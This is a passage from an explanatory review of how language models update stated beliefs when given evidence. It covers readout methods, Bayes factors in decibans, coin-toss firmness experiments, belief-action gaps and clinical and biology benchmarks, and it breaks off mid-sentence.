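# Selective attention and evidence use in language model belief updating

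## Belief, evidence and the steps between a document and an answer

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. People now use these models to judge evidence, giving them clinical notes, search results or experimental data and asking for the probability that a claim is true. Researchers who study belief updating examine how that probability changes when the documents change, and whether the documents caused the change.

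Suppose someone asks a model how likely a claim is, and the model answers 50%. The person adds three reports to the conversation and asks again, and the model answers 80%. The second answer doesn't show which reports, if any, changed the estimate. One report may have caused the whole change while the model ignored the other two, or all three may have counted, with some raising the estimate and others lowering it. The model may also have ignored all three and fallen back on something from its training or reacted to the wording of the second question. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, encounter this problem with biological hypotheses, where a stated probability doesn't show whether a model used the evidence or relied on its prior opinion. They ask the model once with no evidence, then again with progressively more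 experimental results in the prompt, up to sixteen. This helps a good deal, but an answer that changes after a report is added may still have changed for some other reason, such as the extra length of the prompt.

### Belief and update

A language model's "belief" can mean the probability or answer it gives for a proposition when asked in a stated way. This use of the word implies nothing about consciousness. The way of asking is called the readout. Examples are a percentage that the model writes out, the probability it assigns to the word "yes", and the share of "yes" answers over many repeated samples. Evidence is any information that makes the proposition more or less likely, and an update is the change in belief after the model receives a piece of evidence.

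Philosophers usually want more than this. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a model can store information in its internal states without those states being beliefs, since a belief is a state whose standard of correctness is truth. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose conditions that an internal state would have to meet to count as belief-like. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) is more practical. It grants that models may not have beliefs in the human sense, but tests for some of the properties of beliefs, such as whether an answer stays the same when the question is paraphrased, and whether changing one belief also changes the beliefs that follow from it and leaves unrelated ones alone.

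The best support for the thin usage comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked each model 16 different questions about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, and others for a decision or a bet. They then fitted a statistical model in which a single hidden number per case drives all 16 answers, and used it to predict held-back answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put these answers in the right order roughly 80–95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Weaker models scored much lower. Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether the hidden number is a belief, and they concede that a skeptic could accept every result and still deny that it is. The narrower finding that is useful to an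 investigator is that a capable model's stated probability on a yes-or-no question measures something that also shows up in its other choices.

Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about a case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each round of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from which round of reasoning preceded them. The belief therefore belongs to the model together with the text in front of it, including text the model wrote itself. Anyone who compares a single answer from before a report with a single answer from after it can easily mistake chance variation in the reasoning for the effect of the report.

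### Five stages at which evidence can drop out

A document has to get through several steps before an answer can rest on it and acknowledge it.

| Stage | A piece of evidence has reached it if | Where an investigator looks |
|---|---|---|
| Obtained | the model, or the person running it, found the document and opened it | the log of searches and openings |
| Present in the prompt | the relevant content stands in the text that the model receives when it answers | the prompt itself |
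| Registered | its content is recoverable from the model's internal state after reading | the internal state |
| Used | removing or altering it would change the output | the output with and without it |
| Reported | the model's account of its answer names it | the account, next to the removal results |

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) reports a loss at the first stage in search experiments on small collections of fictional documents. In one condition, the user included a wrong guess with the question and asked the model to check it. This lowered the share of trials in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna found at least one document against the guess by 55.5 percentage points, although such documents were always in the collection. Accuracy fell by 43.5 points.

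A system can also find and read a document without its contents reaching the model that makes the decision. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) describes how this happens when one AI agent passes a summary to another. The summary may omit where a claim came from or hide that the sources disagreed, and the second agent cannot recover that information by reasoning further. An auditor who checked only the first agent's log would count the document as read.

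Failures to register are harder to confirm, because a weak search tool can miss information that is present in the model's internal state. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave small models prompts that assign a word to each of two keys, with filler text in between, and then ask for the first key's word. They then used a probe, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's hidden states. On trials where Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, named the wrong word, the probe recovered the right one 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. On the rest, the word may never have registered, or it may have been there in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

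The 74% may include cases where evidence is lost at the next stage, when the model registers it but doesn't use it. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user's meal preference changes from gluten-free to Mediterranean. Both statements are still in the conversation, but the model answers "gluten-free" when asked for the current preference. On errors of this kind, a probe gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% in a Qwen model and 82.2% in a Llama model, compared with 3.2–6.4% when the researchers shuffled the labels as a control.

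A model can use evidence without reporting it. For example, its estimated probability that a machine is faulty might drop when someone deletes a customer complaint from the file, even though its explanation cites only the engineer's inspection. An explanation can also cite a document that made no difference to the estimate. Xiao and Yu mention a benchmark, DiagChain, that separates the evidence an agent observed from the evidence it cites.

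Karim and colleagues put the middle of this sequence into mathematics. Write *V* for the true value, *W* for the prompt, *H* for the hidden state and *Y* for the answer. If the truth can reach the answer only along the chain

V → W → H → Y

then a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, says that the answer can't carry more information about the truth than the hidden state does:

I(V; Y) ≤ I(V; H)

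I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Karim and colleagues call the left-hand side used information and the right-hand side available information. Dividing used by available information gives a routing efficiency between 0 and 1.

The word "only" matters because a model that learned a fact in training can give the right answer with the evidence deleted, so a correct answer doesn't show that it used the prompt. These experiments rule that out by using arbitrary keys and words, but real documents usually don't rule it out. Used information in this sense is also an average over many prompts, whereas the removal test in the table applies to one piece of evidence in one prompt. A model that does its own searching goes through the loop more than once, so what it registers from the first document affects what it looks for next.

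### How earlier text reaches the answer

Almost all large language models today are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers). The vector then passes through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a particular depth is called its hidden state. Researchers also call it the residual stream, because each part of a layer takes it as input and adds its output to the vector. As *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) explains, a hidden state is therefore the sum of the contributions so far. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

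Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron processes each token separately. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the perceptron as refining and enriching the information that attention has gathered.

Attention works through many units called heads. For every token, a head computes a key, which acts as an index entry for what is at that position, and a value, which carries the content. For the token that the model is currently processing, the head also computes a query. It compares the query with the key at each position *i* to get a score *s*, and turns the scores into attention weights:

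aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The head then adds up the values in proportion to their weights and passes the result into the current token's hidden state. Because the weights sum to one, giving more weight to one position leaves less for the others. If a conversation contains three outdated values and one current value, all with equal scores, and no other position receives weight, the current value gets a quarter of the weight. Guo and colleagues use this competition to explain how an old preference can prevail over a newer one.

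The model stores the keys and values as it goes, so every later token can draw on them. In Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized open model with 8 heads in each of 80 layers, a prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 separate links to the 100 tokens before it (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026, *Where is the Mind?*). A transformer that has just read a third report can therefore, in effect, re-read the first two each time it produces a token, instead of keeping only a running verdict on them.

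But a token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the model processes the first report without any information from the second. If the second report corrects the first, the first report's stored keys and values don't change, so the correction has to outweigh the original claim later, when the model answers.

### Two meanings of attention

Psychologists used the word "attention" long before engineers borrowed it. *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020) starts from William James's description of attention as the mind taking hold of one of several possible objects or trains of thought. Psychologists who study vision distinguish overt attention, where the eyes move to a new place, from covert attention, where the gaze stays fixed and the input stays the same but the brain favours one part of it.

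Selective attention means favouring some available information over the rest. In a language model, it can similarly happen at two stages, when the model chooses which documents to open or when it gives one passage more influence than another after reading both. Investigators detect it from the model's behaviour.

Attention weights, the numbers in the formula above, are a different thing. Lindsay thinks the transformer's version of attention has less in common with biological attention than earlier designs had, and suggests that its closest parallel in psychology is priming, where one stimulus influences the processing of the next. Lindsay also warns that the weights don't always explain what a model does. A large weight means that one head in one layer took a lot from one position, but what it took may have no bearing on the answer, and the same report may reach the answer through many other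 heads. Still, when Guo and colleagues redirected attention toward the current value, most of the old-value answers became correct. So a large weight is a reasonable lead, but it takes an intervention to find out whether it affected the answer.

### Odds, Bayes factors and decibans

To say whether an update is too big or too small, an investigator needs a scale for evidence. Bayes' rule supplies one, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim with probability *p* are p/(1 − p), so 50% is odds of 1 and 75% is odds of 3. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

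odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

The fraction on the right is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A factor above 1 supports the hypothesis, a factor below 1 counts against it, and a factor of exactly 1 should leave the belief unchanged. Even a striking report can have a factor close to 1 if it was about as likely to appear whether the hypothesis was true or false.

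Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a Second World War paper that long stayed secret, calls this rule the factor principle and illustrates it with figures he admits are probably wrong. In his example, one man in five dies of heart failure, and two in three of those men die in bed, compared with one in four of the men who die of other causes. Learning that a man died in bed raises the odds that he died of heart failure from 1/4 to 1/4 × 8/3 = 2/3, a probability of 40%.

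With several pieces of evidence the factors multiply, and Turing found it easier to add their logarithms. The unit is the deciban (dB):

evidence in decibans = 10 × log₁₀(Bayes factor)

Turing calculates the odds that a man died of heart failure by adding up the evidence in decibans (dB). The man's dying in bed adds 4.3 dB, his father's death from heart failure adds 3.8, and his bedroom being on the ground floor adds 10, for a total of 18.1. Adding the starting odds of 1/4, or −6 dB, gives about 12.1 dB, or odds of 16 to 1. Good, who was Turing's statistical assistant, writes in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979) that the unit is named after Banbury, the town where the codebreakers had their scoring sheets printed. He adds that a deciban or half a deciban is about the smallest change in the weight of evidence that a person can sense directly.

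Adding the decibans is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent of one another, both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. Two news stories based on the same press release aren't independent, so adding their decibans counts the release twice.

Igoe and colleagues measure a model's update in the same unit, decibans, by subtracting the log-odds of its belief before a new result from the log-odds after it. The difference is the strength of evidence that would have justified the update. Percentage points are a poor substitute, especially near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 60% is an update of 1.8 dB, while going from 89% to 99%, also ten points, is 10.9 dB.

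### An invented example with three reports

The following case and its numbers are invented. The claim is that an electrical fault started a warehouse fire. Before seeing any reports, the model gives the claim a probability of 0.5.

| Report | Content | Bayes factor for an electrical fault |
|---|---|---|
| A | An inspector found melted wiring near the place where the fire began | 4 |
| B | A neighbour recalls that the building's power was off that evening | 1/2 |
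| C | A surveyor lists the floor area and the age of the roof | 1 |

The three reports are independent in Turing's sense. With all three in the prompt, the model answers 0.80. Bayes' rule gives the answer the reports warrant, and removing each report in turn would show which ones the 0.80 depends on. Both checks assume that 0.5 and 0.80 accurately measure what the model believes, but asking differently might have produced different numbers.

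## Measuring the belief before and after the evidence

The 0.5 and the 0.80 in the warehouse example came from asking the model for a number. An investigator could instead have read the token probabilities, sampled the model's answer repeatedly, asked it to rank several possible causes of the fire, or asked whether it would pay for an electrical survey. These methods need different kinds of access to the model and often give conflicting results.

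### Five readouts and their errors

Token probabilities give the finest reading. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tell a model to answer with T for true or F for false, look up the probability of each letter as the first token of the answer, and calculate

belief = P(T) / (P(T) + P(F))

This requires access to the token probabilities, which the companies behind closed models don't always provide. The division can also hide the model's failure to give a permitted answer. If T has a probability of 2% and F has 1%, the formula gives a belief of 67%, even though the model was almost certain to write something else. In the coin-toss experiments in *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) discard a reading if the permitted answers have a combined probability below 30%.

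The timing of the measurement also matters if the model reasons before it answers. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, move through a small maze drawn in text. They cut off its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a direction. The probability it assigned to the direction it eventually took averaged 0.35 over the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 over the last quarter.

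Any model that can write can be asked to state its belief as a percentage. For strong models, that percentage is also a good summary of their other answers. In Smolin and Wilder's experiments, one stated probability from the best models gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all their other answers combined. It was a much poorer summary for weak models. When Pal and colleagues asked models for the probability that a patient had diabetes, the models often refused, probably because of their safety training, so the researchers used token probabilities instead.

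Some researchers have models report confidence in words instead of numbers. The confidence prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) has ten options, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering ten percentage points. These options are too coarse for measuring updates near 0% or 100%. A belief that rises from 91% to 99.9% has moved by about 20 dB in log-odds, but the model would choose "Almost certain" both times.

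Repeated sampling also needs no access to the model's internals, although it costs more. Pal and colleagues draw 100 answers to the same question with some randomness, and take the share that agree with the answer the model gives without randomness. They skipped this for the closed models because of the expense. With 100 samples and a belief near 50%, the share has a standard error of about five percentage points, so a small update would be indistinguishable from sampling noise.

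A deeper problem with sampling is that the share of "yes" answers isn't necessarily the probability the model gives to the claim being true. Someone who thinks a claim is 70% likely but must answer yes or no will sensibly say yes every time. Li and colleagues saw something similar in Google's Gemma-3-27B. After it read records of 16 or more coin tosses, its median probability for heads on the next toss was close to zero, although heads made up between a quarter and three quarters of the tosses.

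Ranking is useful when there are several hypotheses and the model handles numbers badly. But a ranking doesn't show how much more likely the model thinks one hypothesis is than another. If the model already ranked the electrical fault first at 55%, evidence that raises it to 95% doesn't change its rank.

A decision is the measure closest to what most users care about, but it depends on the model's preferences as well as its beliefs. A single decision shows only whether the model's belief is above or below the threshold at which it would act. Smolin and Wilder therefore asked for decisions at several thresholds and worded each threshold in three ways. For a threshold of one third, they told the model to act if the probability was above a third, that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or that a bet would win two points or lose one. A model that maximises the expected result should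 make the same choice under all three wordings. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would bet, so a refused bet from one of them may reflect caution about betting rather than doubt about the claim. The strongest models showed little of this tendency.

### Why both measurements need the same readout

Different ways of measuring a model's confidence can disagree enough to reverse a conclusion. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) tests two older OpenAI models on common and unfamiliar questions. On the unfamiliar ones, confidence measured from token probabilities fell very low, while the confidence the models stated in words stayed too high.

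In a starker case, Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong and recorded how often each model stuck to its answer. A consistent model should stick more often when it is more confident. They scored this relationship from +1, where sticking always rises with confidence, to −1, where it always falls. On short factual questions, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.64 with confidence measured by sampling and −0.89 with confidence measured from token probabilities.

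An update is the difference between two readings, so changing the readout between them will look like a change of belief. Li and colleagues gave the same Llama model a written record of 64 coin tosses and took two readings: the probability of heads as the next token (the "continuation") and the number of heads it expected in the next hundred tosses (the "estimate"). Raising the share of heads in the record from 25% to 75% increased the continuation by about 0.37 but the estimate by only 0.01. When they simply told the model the coin's rate, the estimate followed it almost exactly, while the continuation did not respond to it. An investigator who took the prior from one readout and the posterior from the other could find a large update where nothing had changed, or miss one that had happened.

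Even a change of wording can matter. Asked for the probability of heads on the next toss instead of the expected number in a hundred, the same model gave estimates that followed the 64 tosses far more closely, with a slope of 0.43 instead of 0.02. (A slope of 1 would mean that the estimate rose point for point with the share of heads in the record.)

It is usually best to take the two readings in separate conversations. If the model has already written "50%", it reads that answer when it answers again, which may keep the second answer close to the first. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, separate their questions for a similar reason. Experiments have found that asking people for a belief can change what they do next. With a language model, the investigator can avoid this by starting a new conversation.

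### Two beliefs of 50% that aren't equally firm

Two models can give the same probability and still respond very differently to the next piece of evidence. Take a coin whose chance of heads is unknown, with every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. After *k* heads in *n* tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give a belief of 0.5 in heads. If the next toss is heads, the first belief rises to 0.6 and the second to only 0.512.

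Li and colleagues call the current prediction the content of a belief. They measure separately how many new observations the belief is worth, which is its firmness (their own word is "weight"). They did this in nine open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download, with between 8 and 397 billion parameters. They set up a belief about a coin in one of several ways:

- a record, which lists every toss in order
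- a summary, which gives only the number of heads and tails
- a told rate, where a source with a stated track record reports the chance of heads
- an instruction to assume a particular chance of heads
- steering, where the researchers add a vector to the model's hidden states.

Then they added the same new tosses, usually sixteen, and asked again. To turn the answers into a firmness, they fitted a straight-line relation:

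p_after = c + a·π + S·κ

Here π is the share of heads that the old evidence conveyed, κ is the share of heads in the new tosses, and *c* is a constant. The slope *a* shows how much of the old belief survives, and *S* shows how much the new tosses count. With *m* new tosses, the firmness is

w = m·a / S

For a perfect reasoner, *a* is n/(n + m + 2) and *S* is m/(n + m + 2), so *w* equals *n*, the number of tosses behind the belief. An instruction that the model must obey whatever happens has infinite firmness, because *S* is zero. Using a ratio also removes one source of error, because a readout that squeezes all its answers toward 50% shrinks both slopes equally and leaves *w* unchanged.

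Suppose the old evidence is 32 heads in 64 tosses, which gives 33/66 = 0.5, and 12 of 16 new tosses are heads. The answer should be

(32 + 12 + 1) / (64 + 16 + 2) = 45/82 ≈ 0.549

If the model treats its belief as worth only 13 tosses, the old evidence counts as 6.5 heads in 13:

(6.5 + 12 + 1) / (13 + 16 + 2) = 19.5/31 ≈ 0.63

The same sixteen tosses now move the belief more than two and a half times as far, which no one could have predicted from the original answer of 0.5. The figure of thirteen tosses comes from Li and colleagues, who found it for two of the smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, when they gave the models a summary of 64 tosses and asked about the next one.

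### What 64 tosses were worth

Given 64 tosses, the nine models updated as if they had seen between 20 and 53 when they read a record of the tosses, and between 9 and 151 when they read a summary, depending on the model. The correct figure is 64 in both cases. The table shows the results Li and colleagues report for five of the models, all from Alibaba's Qwen family.

| Model | Record, asked for heads in next 100 | Summary, asked for heads in next 100 | Record, asked about next toss | Summary, asked about next toss |
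|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The largest model is no closer to 64 than the smallest. No single correction would fix the summaries, since some models hold them too firmly and others too loosely. Some of these figures are also averages over very different answers. After reading a summary and sixteen new tosses, Qwen3-235B repeated the old proportion unchanged in 74% of its answers to the expected-count question, and most of its other answers took some account of the new tosses. So a firmness of 100 doesn't mean that the model typically behaved like someone who had seen 100 tosses.

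Li and colleagues also made a simpler comparison that doesn't need the regression. They took records and summaries of 64 tosses that had produced estimates within two percentage points of each other, and added the same sixteen tosses to each. In four of the six models they ran on their own machines, the summary's estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the record's. In Qwen3.8-27B the record's estimate moved 2.5 times as far as the summary's, and in Qwen3-32B the two moved about equally far.

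How much Llama-3.1-8B updated depended as much on the question as on the form of the evidence. When it was told the coin's rate and asked to predict the number of heads in a hundred tosses, sixteen contrary tosses had no effect on its prediction. When asked for the probability of the next toss, it gave the told rate as much weight as 54 tosses. The layout of the new tosses also mattered. In the continuation readout, Llama responded too strongly to sixteen new tosses on a separate line, with a slope of 0.36 compared with 0.20 for a perfect reasoner, but the slope was zero when the same tosses continued the line of the old record.

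Most of this went away when Li and colleagues let three of the models write out their reasoning before answering. A set of 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67, whether it came as a record or as a summary. In nearly all cases, the model wrote down the old counts, added the new ones, and calculated a proportion from the total. It then relied on the counts it had written, even when they were wrong. The true and written counts gave different results in 183 of Qwen3.8-27B's answers, and 179 of those answers followed the written counts. For a record of 64 tosses, the median length of the reasoning ranged from 1,926 to 11,149 tokens, depending on the model.

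Three closed models did better than most of the open ones. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 64, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gave them the weight of 66, although Claude may have counted the tosses in its reasoning, which can't be switched off. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave a record the weight of 67 to 72 tosses but a summary the weight of only 39 to 49.

### Beliefs set by steering

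Steering can make a model give the answer that a record would produce without showing it that record. Li and colleagues took the average difference between the hidden states for records with 75% and 25% heads, and added it once at the last few positions of a sixteen-toss record. This changed the next-toss prediction in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B about as much as a real change in the record would have, and sometimes more.

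The difference appeared when the models saw new evidence. After sixteen new tosses, Llama kept at most 12% of the steered change, compared with 42% for a belief from an actual record. Qwen3-8B kept at most 24%, compared with 43%. A neutral passage of the same length, about a town library, didn't remove the steered belief in either model, so the tosses rather than the extra text undid it.

Qwen3.8-27B behaved differently from the other two models, keeping 34–61% of the steered change after sixteen tosses, more than the 29% it kept from a real record. Unlike the other two, it replaces ordinary attention in three of every four layers with a running state that it carries forward through the text. That might explain why the change lasted, but it was the only model of this kind that the researchers could steer, and it is also newer and larger than the other two. The remaining three local models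 gave no usable continuation to test.

Li and colleagues also tried to steer firmness by adding the difference between the hidden states for 64-toss and 8-toss records to a short record. In Llama, the short record was still worth only 3 to 5 tosses, compared with 17 for the long one. In Qwen3.8-27B, it was still worth 2 to 3, compared with 21.

### Do models keep a count, or read the text again?

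Li and colleagues propose that these models hold an answer without keeping a count of the evidence behind it. Each time someone asks, the model works out the answer again from the text in its context, so the belief is only as firm as the evidence it recovers from that text. On this account, a steered belief gives way easily because no text supports it, and writing out the counts helps because it gives the model a total it can read and use.

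In the most direct test, the researchers let Llama-3.1-8B process all 64 tosses, then blocked everything after the record from attending to the first 48. The last 16 tosses were still visible, and the model had processed them with the earlier ones in view, so if it had been keeping a running count, some of it could have survived in those positions. Instead, firmness fell from 14.4 tosses to 4.2. In another test, they copied the hidden states from the end of a 64-toss record into an 8-toss record, and the model's belief after the short record became no firmer.

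These results make it unlikely that the model carries a running count at the end of the record, but they don't rule out a count altogether. Hiding the 48 tosses weakened the prediction about as much as the firmness, so, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, the test can't detect a separate store of firmness. Hiding the tosses would also have hidden a count spread over many positions. Nobody has found the circuit that does the re-reading, and the durable steered belief in Qwen3.8-27B is hard for the theory to explain, because there was no more text behind that belief than behind Llama's.

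Li and colleagues wrote down seven predictions before testing the larger local models. Their predictions that the question and the form of the evidence would affect firmness held in five of six cases. Their more specific predictions, about how each would affect it, held in only three of the eight cases they could check. All of these results come from one task, coin tosses, which has an exact answer and a count that sums up everything relevant. An inspector's report on melted wiring has no such count, so a model that reasons its way to the right firmness for a coin may have no comparable method for the report.

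### Whether a stated belief governs what the model does

A model could report its beliefs accurately and still not act on them. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, a philosophical paper about Hume and causal learning, proves this with two simple systems. Each sees one demonstration of a switch that is equally likely to copy its input or reverse it, and the demonstration shows which kind of switch it is. Both learn this and, when asked, give the same correct probability that the switch reverses. But when they predict the switch's next output, one uses what it has learned and the other always assumes that the switch copies. The second system is wrong every time the switch reverses, even though its stated beliefs never differ from the first system's.

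Wu grants that the second system may be a poor model of any competent reasoner. But we can't rule it out without assuming something about how reports relate to actions, which is the question at issue. Finding out whether real models resemble this system requires an experiment.

Pal and colleagues tested seven models on 366 open questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. They asked each model for the probability of each event, then showed it a market price and had it bet. A model that gives an event a 60% probability should bet on it at a market price of 45%. No model bet in line with its stated probabilities more than 79% of the time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini often bet against theirs more than half the time. Six of the seven models had chosen the right side in every version of a simpler test with a fair coin, so most of them understood how the bets worked.

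Some of the mismatches could be chance, since a model that forms a new estimate before betting may land on the other side of the market price. But chance alone shouldn't make a model bet against its own stated estimate more than half the time. Treating the price as evidence shouldn't either, because moving an estimate part of the way toward the price makes the bet smaller without changing its side. The prompt is a likelier cause. The sample prompt that Pal and colleagues print for the Metaculus bets contains one worked example, a bet on Yes, whereas their coin-toss prompt has an example for each side. A model that copied the example would bet on Yes too often. Copying would also fit their finding that each model's bets agreed closely across two versions of the task, even though the bets didn't match its stated beliefs.

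Yamin and colleagues tested the same link without assuming the model's preferences. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a separate conversation, what they would do. Suppose a model gives 30% to a group of patients but treats only some of them. If the treated patients turn out to have the disease more often, the model's actions contain information missing from its 30% estimate. The researchers found such information in four medical settings, but only a little in the strongest models. A model that acted and reported at random would show no such information, so they also checked that the models' choices shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose.

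For capable models, this agrees with what Smolin and Wilder found. Agents that take many steps are a harder case. Okcu and colleagues describe three times when their maze-walking model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then chose that direction anyway. They also estimated how much value the model lost by not taking the best action given what it appeared to know, and this loss fell from 0.467 to 0.268 after reasoning. The estimate is rough because it relies on preferences inferred from the model's moves. Those preferences predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions.

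### A short protocol for choosing readouts

1. Pick the readout closest to the way people will use the model. A stated percentage is suitable if a doctor will read the percentage. If the model will order the tests itself, look at which tests it orders.
2. Keep the wording, the answer scale, the position of the question and the reasoning setting the same before and after the evidence, and use a separate conversation for each reading.
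3. Repeat both readings, with fresh reasoning each time. Also take some readings with neutral text of the same length in place of the evidence, to see how much the answer moves anyway.
4. Check a sample of cases with another readout, preferably a decision. If the two readouts move in opposite directions, report both, because an average would hide the disagreement.
5. Test firmness by adding more evidence. In the warehouse case, this could mean showing a fourth report to a model that has read reports A, B and C, and to a copy that someone has simply told "the probability is 0.80".

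## Checking the direction and size of an update

In the invented warehouse case, reports A (melted wiring), B (the power was off) and C (floor area and roof) are worth +6.0, −3.0 and 0 decibans (dB), which add up to +3.0 dB. Starting from a belief of 0.50 (0 dB), the model should have moved to 0.67, or odds of 2 to 1. It answered 0.80, which is odds of 4 to 1 or +6.0 dB, so its update was twice as large in decibans as it should have been.

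A model that ignored report B would give exactly this answer, but so would a model that made one of several other mistakes.

| Possible mistake | A | B | C | Total (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored B | +6 | 0 | 0 | +6 |
| Gave A one and a half times its proper weight | +9 | −3 | 0 | +6 |
| Took the old roof as a sign of old wiring | +6 | −3 | +3 | +6 |
| Gave A half its weight and read B backwards | +3 | +3 | 0 | +6 |

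We can't distinguish these cases by the size of the update. A correct answer wouldn't show that the model had weighed all the evidence properly either, because a model that ignored B and gave A half its proper weight would also arrive at 0.67.

Real documents add another difficulty because nobody knows their Bayes factors. Researchers can instead check whether a model's updates are consistent with one another, or compare them with what turned out to be true, with the probabilities the model itself gives to the evidence, or with the updates of human forecasters. These methods don't always give the same result.

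### Direction and strength

An investigator can often tell which way a piece of evidence points without knowing its Bayes factor. For example, they can give the model only report B and check that the probability it assigns to an electrical fault falls. Replacing the neighbour's recollection with the power company's record of the outage should then lower that probability further.

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, ran both checks on intensive-care records. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for the risk that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. Then they made the patient's breathing measurements better or worse by three different amounts while keeping the model's earlier assessment the same.

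| Change in the measurements | Mean rise in risk when worse | Mean fall in risk when better |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 16.4 points | 11.7 points |
| Moderate | 30.9 points | 18.7 points |
| Strong | 45.2 points | 25.6 points |

The model's estimate moved in the right direction in at least 97% of cases when the measurements got worse, and in 87–92% when they improved. Stronger changes in the measurements nearly always produced larger updates. Measurements that only repeated information the model already had moved the estimate by 0.7 points on average.

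The model reacted more to bad news than to good news. Part of this is arithmetic, since a 20% risk can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20. Zeng and Zhang therefore divided each update by the room available in that direction. The gap then reversed slightly for subtle changes but remained for moderate and strong ones. This correction differs from converting to decibans. Below 50%, equal updates in decibans use up more of the available room going down than going up, so dividing by the room should make the model look more responsive to good news. Yet the tilt toward bad news was largest among the patients with the lowest starting risk, so the choice of scale probably doesn't explain it. Lopsided evidence is harder to rule out, because a drop in blood oxygen may be better evidence of trouble than an equal rise is of recovery, and nobody has measured the two Bayes factors.

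In a separate experiment, Zeng and Zhang kept the measurements fixed and changed the earlier risk estimate in the prompt. Raising it from 10% to 90% increased the model's new estimate by 26 points. Whether that is too much depends on where the earlier estimate came from. The model should use an estimate that summarises information it can no longer see, but if the estimate is only its own previous guess from the same records, using it counts the evidence twice. When the model saw its actual earlier assessments, its error grew in 46% of cases and shrank in 30%.

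A model can pass the tests of direction and strength and still forecast barely better than chance. When given two records, only one of which preceded ventilation within a day, Qwen3-8B assigned that record the higher risk only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Investigators need data on actual outcomes to check whether updates are the right size.

### A biology benchmark with known outcomes

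EDB-Bio, the benchmark that Igoe and colleagues built for their experiments with biological hypotheses, provides those outcomes. It contains 96,000 hypotheses in three areas:

- whether a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a line of cancer cells
- whether a line of cancer cells depends on a gene to grow
- whether a genetic variant is associated with a human trait.

For each hypothesis, a real experiment or study has tested the claim directly, but its result is hidden from the model. The model is given up to sixteen results from other experiments, some closely related and some deliberately irrelevant. One hypothesis is that the cancer drug encorafenib raises the activity of the gene LINC00342 in a stomach cancer cell line. The evidence includes a result where the drug lowered the gene's activity in lung cancer cells and one where it raised the activity by a similar amount in skin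 cancer cells. The hidden result supported the hypothesis.

Igoe and colleagues score the final probabilities with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for true and 0 for false). Lower scores are better. Half of the hypotheses are true, and a forecaster who ignored the evidence and always answered 50% would score 0.25. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (0.288) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (0.277) both did worse than that.

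Given one true and one false hypothesis, the models gave the true one a higher probability about 74–75% of the time, but their probabilities were too low overall. Igoe and colleagues chose the hypotheses so that half would be true, whereas only about 9% of drug effects and 10% of gene dependencies in the raw data pass the threshold. Starting from these rates could explain the low probabilities, even if the models judged the evidence well. Consistent with this explanation, Claude Opus 5 beat the baseline on genetic associations, where positive findings are common, with a score of 0.202. However, telling the models to start from 50% helped only modestly and made them worse at ranking the hypotheses.

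A simple correction, fitted to hypotheses whose outcomes were known, brought both models to about 0.20. It stretches and shifts the log-odds of every answer in the same way:

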